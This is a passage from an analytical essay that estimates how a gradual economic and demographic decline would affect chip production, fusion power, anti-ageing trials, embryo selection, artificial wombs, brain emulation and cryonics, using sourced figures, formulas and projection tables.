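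Concentrating resources could probably keep chip production going even if world output fell by half, provided the fall was gradual and at least one large region kept most of the supply chain. It would help much less if trade broke up so quickly that no region had all the necessary machines, because chipmakers couldn't buy EUV machines if the company that makes them no longer existed.

### When only the money disappears

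People could easily mistake a fall in AI investment for the start of industrial decline. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can't borrow the difference for ever. If investors lost patience, orders for chips could fall by half within a year, even though the fabs, engineers and power stations were all still there.

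Goedecke compares this with American railways in the nineteenth century. When the boom collapsed in 1873, about a third of the railway companies went bankrupt, but the survivors bought the lines cheaply and ran trains on them for another century. New owners could likewise keep using the data centres of bankrupt AI companies. Companies can also pause building a chip factory and finish it later. Intel stopped work on its Fab 42 in Arizona in 2014 because it had too few customers for the chips. It decided in 2017 to finish the factory and had it in production by 2020, so the project was delayed by several years without any loss of industrial capacity.

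A long enough slump could turn into a real loss of manufacturing ability, since idle engineers find other jobs and small suppliers close, as the makers of Fogbank discovered. Prices can give an early sign of this. Chip prices fall when investment collapses, because hardly anyone is buying, but old chips become more valuable every year when factories can no longer make new ones. V100s cost $10,000 each at launch. Cao and colleagues paid around $200 each for theirs in 2024, and by March 2026 the price was about $60, so buyers evidently expected better chips to be plentiful.

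## Could fusion power arrive in time to matter?

Unlike the other technologies, fusion could relieve an energy shortage, one of the suspected causes of decline. Companies promise to open the first plants between 2028 and the early 2030s. Even if they meet those dates, fusion will probably not supply enough electricity to offset a decline before the late 2050s, and other energy sources may well do so sooner.

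### How a fusion plant would work

Most projects plan to use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, as fuel. When their nuclei join, they form helium and a neutron, which carries four-fifths of the energy released. Nuclei repel each other, so they join only if they collide very fast. Reaching that speed in practice means heating the fuel to between 100 and 200 million degrees Celsius, which turns it into a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

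The plasma also has to be dense enough, and keep its heat long enough, for fusion to release more energy than escapes. The denser it is, the less time it needs to hold its heat. A *tokamak* holds a thin plasma for seconds or minutes inside a ring-shaped magnetic field. Laser fusion compresses a fuel capsule to a very high density, and the reaction is over in less than a billionth of a second.

*Plasma gain* is the fusion energy divided by the energy that heats the plasma or hits the capsule. A gain above 1 is often reported as "net energy", but a plant also loses energy when it powers its heaters or lasers, and again when it turns heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, combine these losses in one formula:

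electricity sold / electricity used = *c* × *h* × (*G* + 1) − 1

Here *G* is the plasma gain, *c* is the share of heat that the turbines convert to electricity, and *h* is the share of the plant's own electricity that reaches the fuel as heat. The assumed value of *c* is about 0.4. Typical values of *h* are 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers.

| Plasma gain | Sold per unit used, tokamak | Sold per unit used, laser plant |
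|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 25 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 27 | 3.0 |

A negative number means the plant uses more electricity than it generates. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant needs a gain of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers. Their figure for magnets is based on less efficient heating than in the table.

### Where the main projects stand

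The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a fuel capsule about two millimetres wide. In December 2022 it became the first fusion experiment to produce more energy than was delivered to the target. In its record shot, in April 2025, 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity from the grid for each shot, so the record shot produced only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew, and produced it as heat. NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, and it fires at most a few times a day. A power plant would have to fire several times a second.

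No tokamak has yet reached a gain of 1. The closest was JET, in England, with 0.64 in 1997. JET later set a record for total energy, 69 megajoules in a single experiment, but at a gain of only 0.37 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, should reach a gain of 10, though it will not generate electricity. Its official schedule (ITER, 2024) has research starting in 2034, the magnets reaching full energy in 2036, and experiments with deuterium and tritium beginning in 2039. Workers lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor core into place in late November 2026, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

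Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to overtake ITER with a much smaller tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets use newer types of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. They produce a stronger field, so they can hold a hot plasma in less space. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) says outside reviewers doubted only whether anyone could build such magnets. The company has since tested 13 of the main magnets and found hardly any difference between them. It designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so the reactor could miss that target by a wide margin and still exceed a gain of 1.

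Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to switch SPARC on in 2027. Its first power plant, in Virginia, should deliver about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*. This is the most credible of the private schedules, but SPARC will run in pulses of about ten seconds and will not produce its own tritium. Even if SPARC succeeds, the first plant would still have to demonstrate continuous operation and a fuel supply.

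Helion, another American company, has set the earliest target dates and has a worse record of meeting them. It compresses plasma with magnets in short pulses and intends to draw electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, describes how its targets have changed. Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity as soon as 2024. It now aims only at "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it made. The company originally said its first commercial plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and an executive has ruled out full power of 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030.

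Two physicists published doubts about Helion's design in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than older machines did, and that each pulse ends before the fuel cools.

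A remark by Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, suggests how much depends on that recovery. Power electronics lose 5 to 10% of the electricity that passes through them, and he said that halving the loss could double a plant's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*. On the simplest reading, cutting a 10% loss to 5% doubles the output only if the plant was selling about 5% of the electricity circulating inside it, so a small shortfall anywhere else would leave it with nothing to sell.

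Pacific Fusion is at an earlier stage. It broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency. It plans to crush the fuel with a huge electrical pulse instead of lasers. The magazine POWER reports that a prototype fired more than 3,000 times and delivered its pulses with 95% efficiency. By Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb, a plant with such an efficient driver would need a gain of only about 10, compared with 100 for lasers, but the company has not yet shown any gain.

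### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration drew up five possible funding paths for developing a demonstration fusion plant. The planners expected the largest budget to produce a plant by 1990 and a moderate budget to produce one by 2005. On the lowest path, with funding roughly level, they expected no plant. Congress raised spending for a few years and then cut it, and from the mid-1980s the budget was mostly below the level of the lowest path.

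Nobody tried the plan's generous budgets, and large fusion machines have had problems that no planner foresaw, so the plan does not prove that the field lacked only money, as supporters of fusion often claim. For a declining society, the plan's lowest funding path matters most. A small enough budget pays for salaries and existing machines but never for the next machine, so halving fusion's budget could prevent fusion power permanently instead of delaying it.

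| Milestone | Earlier date | Outcome or present date |
|---|---|---|
| American demonstration plant, moderate budget | 2005 | Never built |
| NIF reaches a gain above 1 | 2012 | December 2022 |
| ITER begins operating | Mid-2010s | 2034 |
| ITER uses deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |
| SPARC reaches a gain above 1 | 2025 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Helion's Polaris produces net electricity | 2024 | No date |

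Every date in the table slipped, so it makes sense to push back the new ones too, as with the peak-oil forecasts. Commonwealth Fusion Systems gave itself four years in 2021 and will need at least six. If its power plant also takes 50% longer than planned, the date will move from 2032 to about 2035. ITER's 2024 schedule put its use of deuterium and tritium four years later than its 2016 schedule did. If the date keeps slipping by four years every eight years, ITER will start using them in 2054.

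That is probably too pessimistic, because ITER's assembly has recently gone faster than planned. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth section was in place almost six months early. ITER will also start in 2034 with a more complete machine and 27 months of research, instead of the brief, low-energy test it had planned for 2025.

### Net energy, the first plant and a useful share

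The arrival of fusion could mean net energy in the fuel, the first commercial plant, or a substantial share of the world's energy. Only the third would do much about a decline. An experiment achieved net energy in the fuel in 2022, and a tokamak may match it in 2027 or soon after. The first commercial plant might come in the 2030s if Commonwealth Fusion Systems' schedule is roughly right, or in the 2040s if its plant works but costs too much for anyone to order a second.

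The world's electricity supply averages about 3,500 gigawatts. If it fell by 1% a year, the loss in the first year would be 35 gigawatts, which is the output of 88 plants of 400 megawatts each running without interruption. Builders would have to finish that many plants every year to keep the supply level.

Say that ten such plants are running by 2040, with a combined output of 4 gigawatts, and that capacity then doubles at a steady rate. The time to reach any target is

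years = doubling time × log₂(target / 4 gigawatts)

For fusion to supply a tenth of today's electricity, it would have to produce 350 gigawatts, which is about six and a half doublings from a start of roughly 4 gigawatts. Nuclear fission is the closest guide to how long those doublings might take. World fission capacity rose roughly eightfold in the 1970s, doubling about every three years. It took eight years to double in the 1980s, and has grown by less than a quarter since 1990.

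| Doubling time | Similar growth in the past | New plants offset a 1% yearly loss | A tenth of today's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Fission in the 1970s | 2056 | 2059 |
| 5 years | – | 2070 | 2072 |
| 8 years | Fission in the 1980s | 2093 | 2092 |

Solar capacity has doubled slightly faster than the top row since 2010, but solar panels are mass-produced, while a fusion plant is a large construction project. The history of fission provides a check on the calculation. The first reactor to supply a grid started in 1954, and fission reached a tenth of the world's electricity nearly thirty years later, in the early 1980s. A fusion industry that began in 2033 and grew as quickly would reach that share in the early 2060s.

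Starting with one plant in 2040 instead of ten would delay every date by more than three doublings, which is ten years in the top row and 27 in the bottom one. Offsetting a decline in oil and gas as well as electricity would take about one more doubling. Fission grew while the world economy was growing, but in a shrinking economy each doubling of fusion would take a larger share of the remaining steel, cranes and welders.

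A slow decline would hardly delay the first fusion plant, provided somebody kept paying for it, but it could easily prevent the next thousand from being built. If the first plant needs fifteen more years of work at today's rate, and industrial capacity and research fall by 2% a year from now on, the work would take about eighteen years and end with 70% of today's capacity.

### What fusion needs from industry

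| Need | Where it comes from now | Main weakness in a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting tape | A few specialised makers | Few other large customers |
| Tritium | Mostly Canadian fission reactors | Half of it decays every 12 years |
| Lithium, to make more tritium | Mines that serve the battery industry | Hardly any |
| Resistant walls | Tungsten and special steels | Nobody has tested them under years of fusion neutrons |
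| Power electronics | Specialised chipmakers | Small market |
| Skilled builders | Teams at a handful of projects | They leave when orders stop |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has ordered 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape from one Japanese manufacturer, Fujikura, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). SPARC contains about half that amount. The company won't say how much a power plant needs, but building 88 plants a year would take about 440,000 kilometres of tape annually even if each plant used only as much as SPARC. The company's supply chain already includes more than 1,000 companies in over 30 countries, so a breakdown in trade would hurt fusion as well as AI.

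Power electronics pose a milder version of the chip problem. OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* explains that only suppliers outside the United States make the switches Helion needs. The American government is paying to change that. The switches descend from a device engineers have used for decades, and making them doesn't require the most advanced chip factories.

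Tritium supply is another difficulty. A plant the size of the one in Virginia would use about 60 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, which is more than the whole civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the blanket also needs a material such as lead or beryllium that multiplies them. Nobody has yet run a complete system of this kind. The plant would consume only a couple of tonnes of natural lithium a year, although the blanket would hold much more.

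A society could not store tritium until conditions improved. If fusion research stopped for 25 years, three-quarters of the stock would have decayed, and the fission reactors that produce it might have closed by then.

The neutrons also damage the walls around the plasma, making metal brittle and radioactive. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ITER switched its planned walls from beryllium to tungsten, at considerable cost, so that early high-power experiments would not wear them out. A commercial plant would produce far more neutrons than ITER, and its owners might have to use remote-controlled machines to replace the inner parts every few years.

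The builders' skills would probably be lost first, because a welder who learned from building one machine could retire before anyone orders the next. European companies took 16 years to make their five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel, with more than two million hours of labour and 750 kilometres of welds, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. An overlooked chemical detail also caused trouble at ITER, as it had with Fogbank. Chlorine left over from silver plating and stress from bending and welding together cracked the cooling pipes of a heat shield. Workers had to lift out an installed section and replace the pipes, and the setbacks added about €5 billion to ITER's cost, as Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports.

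Chipmakers can stay in business between AI orders by selling chips for phones and computers, but fusion suppliers have only a few customers, all funded by investors or governments. In a decline, those customers could disappear long before lithium or tungsten ran short.

Late funding has already set NIF back, even though it is in a rich country. Brunton (2026), NIF's director, says in *National Ignition Facility Update* that delays in funding maintenance kept staff from dealing with known risks in time, and debris then damaged the optics. He had to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules, less than the record shot used, while crews repaired the 32 worst beamlines. An upgrade due in 2032 should raise the fusion energy above 30 megajoules, for a gain of about 12. Both the upgrade and the remaining repairs depend on further funding.

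### Murphy's energy trap

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks that a society could see an energy shortage coming and still fail to escape it. On his blog, Do the Math, he calls this the *energy trap*. While fossil fuels are cheap, nobody hurries to replace them. Once they decline, the society has to build panels, turbines or reactors, which take a lot of energy to make. Since a government can't borrow energy the way it borrows money, it has to take it from people who are already short, so the building work makes the shortage worse for the first few years.

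Suppose a society has 100 units of energy a year, and its supply falls by 2 units every year. It can replace the lost supply with a source that lasts 40 years and returns ten times the energy needed to build it. Each unit of yearly output then takes 4 units of energy to build, so the society must use 8 units a year to replace the 2 it loses.

| Year | Energy for everything else, if it doesn't build | If it builds |
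|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 | 60 | 90 |

Building is clearly better after year five, but a politician facing an election in year four would do better to wait. Murphy says people are not "particularly talented" at accepting sacrifices that last for decades.

The trap is worse for a source that takes a long time to build. The table assumes that new equipment starts working the following year. If construction takes eight years, the society keeps losing 2 units a year while it waits, and ends up with 76 units instead of 90. It would be worse off than a society that did nothing until year twelve. Nobody knows how much energy it will take to build a commercial fusion plant, but construction will certainly take years. A society that waited for an energy shortage before turning to fusion would therefore have chosen one of the hardest ways to end the shortage.

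Solar power largely avoids the trap. A modern panel generates as much energy as was used to make it in about a year, and a solar farm can be built in a few months. At that rate, the society in the table would use only 2 units a year to build panels, keep 96 for everything else, and be better off from year three. Batteries and power lines also take energy to build, so the real figure would be somewhat worse. Murphy also writes that wind and solar would need more than a century to replace the world's present energy supply at their recent rate of expansion. This assumes that annual installations never grow, but they have grown almost every year.

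His argument works better as a warning against delay than as a forecast. A society that builds new energy sources while energy is still plentiful can easily spare the energy needed to build them, and much of the world is now doing this with solar power.

### Would a declining world need fusion?

Fusion may not be needed to prevent an energy decline. The world added 585 gigawatts of renewable capacity in one recent year, which produces perhaps 100 gigawatts averaged over day and night. That equals the output of 250 plants like those planned for Virginia, and is almost three times what the world would need to offset a 1% yearly loss of electricity. Fusion would not match that until the 2050s, even on the fastest path in the earlier table.

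Fission is fusion's closer rival because it too can run at night and supply heat to factories. It already produces about 9% of the world's electricity. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes the claim that nuclear power could supply cheap electricity for "hundreds or thousands of years". The post rejects this hope, partly because the waste heat from ever-growing energy use would eventually warm the planet. That objection is reasonable for centuries of further growth but hardly applies to a world whose energy use is shrinking.

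A society able to build fusion plants could almost certainly build fission plants, which need no plasma, tritium or superconductors. The reverse isn't true, so fission would remain possible further into a decline. Fusion's advantages are that it can't melt down and leaves much less long-lived waste. These could matter a great deal to voters who refuse to have a fission plant nearby, but a society severely short of energy would probably object less to fission.

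Failing to develop fusion would be a smaller loss than failing to develop advanced AI, since other power sources can do most of what fusion would do. Fusion would still be valuable in places with little sun or wind, and in a richer world that wanted far more energy than it uses today.

### AI in fusion research

AI might help the first fusion power plant arrive sooner. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed that an AI trained by reinforcement learning could control the magnets of a real tokamak and hold the plasma in several shapes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a system of AI agents that took a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in plain English, set up the physics simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new design.

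Better capsule designs can greatly increase the yield of laser fusion. NIF's record came from a capsule with tungsten distributed more smoothly in its shell, which kept shell material from mixing with the fuel. This raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot with the older design, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). If AI agents can search such designs much faster than people, laser fusion could improve without larger lasers. But NIF would still need about 24 times its record gain to reach the level that Wurzel and Hsu consider practical, and the laboratory has not yet reported a record from an AI-designed capsule.

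AI has less effect on the slowest work. Of fifteen years to a first plant, perhaps five go to design and analysis and ten to making parts, assembling them and running tests. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall only to ten and a half years. Speeding up the rest would require robots that can weld and assemble, or designs that need much less welding. ITER's experience suggests that good designs could also save years after the design stage, since a mistake in specifying the cooling pipes took years to fix.

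In a decline, AI might help more by preserving what engineers know. NIF's staff can now use AI to search more than 98,000 problem reports from 22 years of operation, which list symptoms, causes and repairs. A new crew could learn from such reports how to keep an ageing machine running after its builders had retired. But AI could not supply what nobody had written down, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

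## Would life extension, human enhancement and brain emulation still arrive?

Most of these technologies need much less industry than advanced AI or fusion power, but they need more time. Doctors have to wait for patients to age before they can tell whether a treatment extends life, and a child chosen for ability has to grow up before anyone can judge the result. A slow decline would probably leave enough time to develop better treatments for old age and incubators that save very premature babies. Much longer lives, pregnancies entirely outside the body and working copies of human brains could easily take so long that industry would decline too far to support the work.

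### Drugs that slow ageing need long trials

In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues found four proteins that return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. *Partial reprogramming* uses some of them briefly to make an old cell work like a young one without changing its type, so a nerve cell stays a nerve cell. If the process goes too far, the cell can become cancerous.

Life Biosciences (2026), a company in Boston, reported the first results in people in October. Three patients had glaucoma, which destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. Each received one injection of a virus carrying the genes for three of Yamanaka's proteins, and took an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. Nobody had a serious side effect, and two of the three did better on a standard visual field test.

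The trial had no comparison group, and people often improve on this test with practice. James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist who was not involved in the trial, thinks the treatment may have strengthened signals from surviving cells without regenerating any tissue, according to Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ*. The company plans to treat about 18 people and monitor them for cancer and other harm for five years, according to The News International's *Can aging be reversed?*. Larger trials would have to follow, and these would still cover only the eye. Treating the whole body would put every organ at risk of cancer.

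Showing that a drug slows ageing itself takes much longer. Suppose a pill makes people age 20% more slowly from the age of 65. About 1.5% of 65-year-olds die each year, and the death rate doubles with about every eight years of age. After five years, people on the pill would be biologically only one year younger than others their age, so it would have prevented few deaths. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect on deaths.

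| Length of trial | Death rate at the end, with the pill | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% lower | 170,000 |
| 10 years | 16% lower | 16,000 |
| 20 years | 29% lower | 1,500 |

A decline hardly affects this kind of waiting, because a twenty-year trial takes twenty years in a poor society too. If a treatment needs fifteen years of laboratory work at today's pace and then a twenty-year trial, a decline that halves the pace of research every 30 years would delay it by only about three years. The greater danger is that a war, a bankruptcy or a budget cut ends the trial early. If the chance of that is 3% each year, only 54% of twenty-year trials would finish, compared with 86% of five-year ones.

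Researchers hope to avoid the wait with *ageing clocks*, which estimate a person's biological age from substances in the blood. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that six such clocks gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. But sick lungs may make the blood look older, so the drug could have produced those readings by treating the disease, without slowing ageing. A trial in healthy people would be a better test, but researchers would still have to show that people with younger readings live longer, which takes years.

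### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Laboratories can reliably find an extra chromosome or a single faulty gene in an embryo. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Companies add these effects up into a *polygenic score*.

One of these companies, Nucleus Genomics, says that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, instead of an average one, adds about 7 IQ points, and that choosing from five adds about 5. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) contrasts this with a 2019 study's estimates of about 3 points for ten embryos and about 2.5 for five.

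A standard formula explains most of the difference:

expected gain = *r* × *s* × *e*

Here *r* is the correlation between score and ability among siblings, *s* is how much siblings typically differ (about 10.6 IQ points), and *e* is how far the best of several embryos usually lies above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. Nucleus says its score accounts for 19% of the variation between siblings. That makes *r* about 0.44 and the gain about 7 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound if its accuracy claim is correct. The 2019 figures correspond to a score that accounts for only about 4%.

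The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says doctors should not yet use this kind of screening. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that polygenic scores partly reflect social circumstances and work poorly for people without European ancestry.

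Nucleus tested its score on 40,000 siblings, who mostly grew up in the same homes, so social differences between families can't explain much of the result. But the siblings all had European ancestry, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about ancestry. The watchdog's complaint matters more to parents than to society, because with a correlation of 0.44, the top-scoring embryo will often not be the brightest, even if selection raises average intelligence.

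Larger gains would need more embryos or a different method. With a hundred embryos, the formula gives nearly 12 points. The startup Conception is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, which could make it possible to create that many embryos. Gene editing would not depend on which variants an embryo happens to inherit, but editing for intelligence would mean safely changing hundreds of variants when researchers often don't know which ones have an effect. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) says it is unclear how embryo editing would affect the species.

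### From a selected child to a researcher

Even a perfect method of embryo selection would not help research for about 25 years, because the children would first have to grow up and train. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, only hundreds of children worldwide had been selected by polygenic score as of 2025, and the oldest known were just over five. A full cycle of treatment cost $50,000 to $200,000.

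Demand for embryo screening could grow quickly if the price fell. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to use it for non-medical traits. Suppose, very optimistically, that parents use it for a tenth of the world's newborns from 2040 onwards, and that each of these children gains 7 IQ points. Suppose also that all researchers have an IQ above 130 and work from age 25 to 65. About 2.3% of people normally have an IQ that high, compared with 6.3% of the selected group, so the supply of researchers would eventually rise by 18%.

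The table compares this with a population that starts to fall in 2056, when Hanson expects it to peak. The two middle columns show the number of researchers, as a share of the peak, if there is no selection.

| Year | Halving time of 60 years | Halving time of 30 years | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2065: the first large group starts work | 90% | 81% | Almost none |
| 2085: about half of researchers were born after 2040 | 72% | 51% | 9% |
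| 2105: all of them were | 57% | 32% | 18% |

By 2105 selection would make up for only a small part of the loss. Parents would have to select about 43% of all children to cancel the slower decline, and even selecting every child would not cancel the faster one. If the true gain is only 3 points, selecting a tenth of newborns would add 6% to the number of researchers.

If a few exceptional people make most of the great discoveries, selection would matter more than its effect on the average suggests, because it would multiply the number of people with an IQ above 145 in the selected group by about four. But they would start work in 2065, 18 years after 2047, the date by which AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. An AI company can also put a better model to work within months and run thousands of copies of it.

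### Artificial wombs

The most advanced artificial wombs are incubators for babies born about four months early. These babies' lungs are too immature for air, so the devices keep them in warm fluid and supply oxygen and food through the umbilical cord. In 2026 the fetaLife project in Barcelona announced that it had kept a sheep fetus alive this way for 21 days, up from 12 in 2023, as Onda Cero's *BCNatal aconsegueix mantenir un fetus prematur en una placenta artificial* reports. One of the project's sheep, Gaia, was living normally on a farm at 18 months.

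The hardest step is moving the baby from the mother to the machine. Contact with the outside world makes the umbilical cord close, and a human baby at this stage weighs only 400 or 500 grams, according to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos*. The Barcelona team hopes to treat the first babies in late 2028 or early 2029, and doesn't expect general use before 2035. Matt Kemp, who leads a similar project in Australia, told reporters that artificial placentas are at least 10 to 15 years away, because each improvement reveals new problems (Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026)). His caution is reasonable, since one healthy sheep is little evidence of how often the method would fail in people.

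Artificial womb research costs little compared with AI or fusion. Preclinical research in Barcelona cost just over 11 million euros, and the company formed to continue it is seeking another 8 million for the clinical phase, according to El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of the price of a new chip factory. A much poorer society could pay for the research, although each baby would still need a modern hospital and a large team.

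Replacing pregnancy altogether is a different problem. Researchers have kept human embryos alive in a dish for about two weeks, and the incubators are for babies from the 22nd week of pregnancy. During the about four months in between, the organs form and the placenta grows into the mother's tissue. Nobody can reproduce this development outside a body, and the Barcelona team isn't trying to.

### Copying a brain

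A *brain emulation* has to reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up.

Fruit flies are the most advanced case. In September 2026 American researchers, working with Google, published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain with more than 300 million connections (International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*). Programmers soon used the data to make virtual flies play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the virtual fly in one popular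 video had learned a single piece of music and hardly used its eyes.

Critics also point out that biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons since 1986, but still have no convincing digital worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds. For that, researchers need recordings from living animals, and the best recordings cover only about half the worm's neurons. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons out of 70 million, and no foreseeable method could record a whole human brain. So they would have to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, which they can't yet do.

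Scanning a human brain would also be a large industrial project. *Expansion microscopy* makes preserved tissue swell to many times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections between neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical post from 2026, estimates that a one-year scan would take 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. The process destroys the brain, so a team that missed an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. No one knows the rules by which connections change as a brain learns. Without them, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory.

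Computers are less of an obstacle. In 2024 a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips, though the simulation ran 120 times slower than real time and the team had to guess how the neurons were connected. According to the sceptical post, one realistic emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. Even in the worst case described earlier, the equivalent of 800,000 H100s would remain twenty years after all chip factories had closed, enough to run at least twenty emulations.

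Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives optimistic dates for brain emulation in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain could take three to eight years. A mouse brain could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would combine data from many people, so it would not preserve any one person.

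These dates assume much more money than the field has. According to the sceptical post, current funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so raising $30 billion would take about a thousand years. The four largest American technology companies spend $30 billion on data centres and other capital in about two weeks, so a shrinking society could afford that sum if somebody important wanted to spend it. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and most of them could leave the field after a decade without funding.

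AI could change the schedule more than decline would. Schons doubts that AI would speed up every step, because some steps are limited by the speed of chemistry and living tissue. The sceptical post makes the same point but estimates that with superintelligent AI, the remaining work on brain emulation might take only about a year, or somewhat longer if anything went wrong. If that is roughly right, brain emulation will probably arrive soon after advanced AI, and a society that never develops advanced AI will struggle to develop it.

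### Cryonics depends on maintenance

*Cryonics* companies store the bodies or heads of dead people in liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The storage vessels resemble large vacuum flasks and need no electricity, but the nitrogen slowly boils away, so someone has to keep topping it up until that medicine is invented.

Cryonics has a bad early record. In the 1970s a cryonics society in California ran out of money when relatives stopped paying, and the bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thawed. James Bedford, whose body went into storage in 1967, is the only person stored before 1974 who is still frozen. His family looked after his body for years when companies could not.

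A long decline would make preserved bodies wait longer and make their upkeep less certain. If the company storing a body has a 1% chance of failing each year, the body has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.1%, the body has a 74% chance of lasting three centuries. Few companies have been that reliable, though some universities and religious orders have. A customer who needs inventions from after Hanson's centuries-long pause is relying mainly on the caretakers to keep the body preserved until then.

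It is also doubtful that there is anything to revive. Nobody has frozen a whole mammal to this temperature and revived it. *Where We Go From Here*, from Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, argues that brain preservation is scientifically "a solved matter" and that only engineering remains. By preservation, Carboncopies means keeping the brain's wiring intact. Chemicals can do that, but they also kill the tissue, so the person could return only as an emulation, if at all. Chemically fixed tissue does decay much more slowly than untreated tissue, though, and a brain preserved this way might survive a few weeks without nitrogen.

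### Could longer lives or artificial wombs slow the decline?

If low fertility causes the decline, some of these technologies could act on the cause. Suppose a treatment let people live to 120 instead of 80, but they had no more children than before. A population that halves every 60 years would eventually be about twice as large at any date as it would have been without the treatment, which is equivalent to delaying the decline by 59 years. If the population halved every 30 years, the delay would be about 45 years. After that, the population would shrink as fast as before.

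The extra people would help research only if the added years were healthy. Hanson notes that young people innovate more, so a society of healthy centenarians might still produce fewer new ideas per person. But it would lose experienced engineers much more slowly, and keeping such engineers longer could have prevented some of the trouble with Fogbank.

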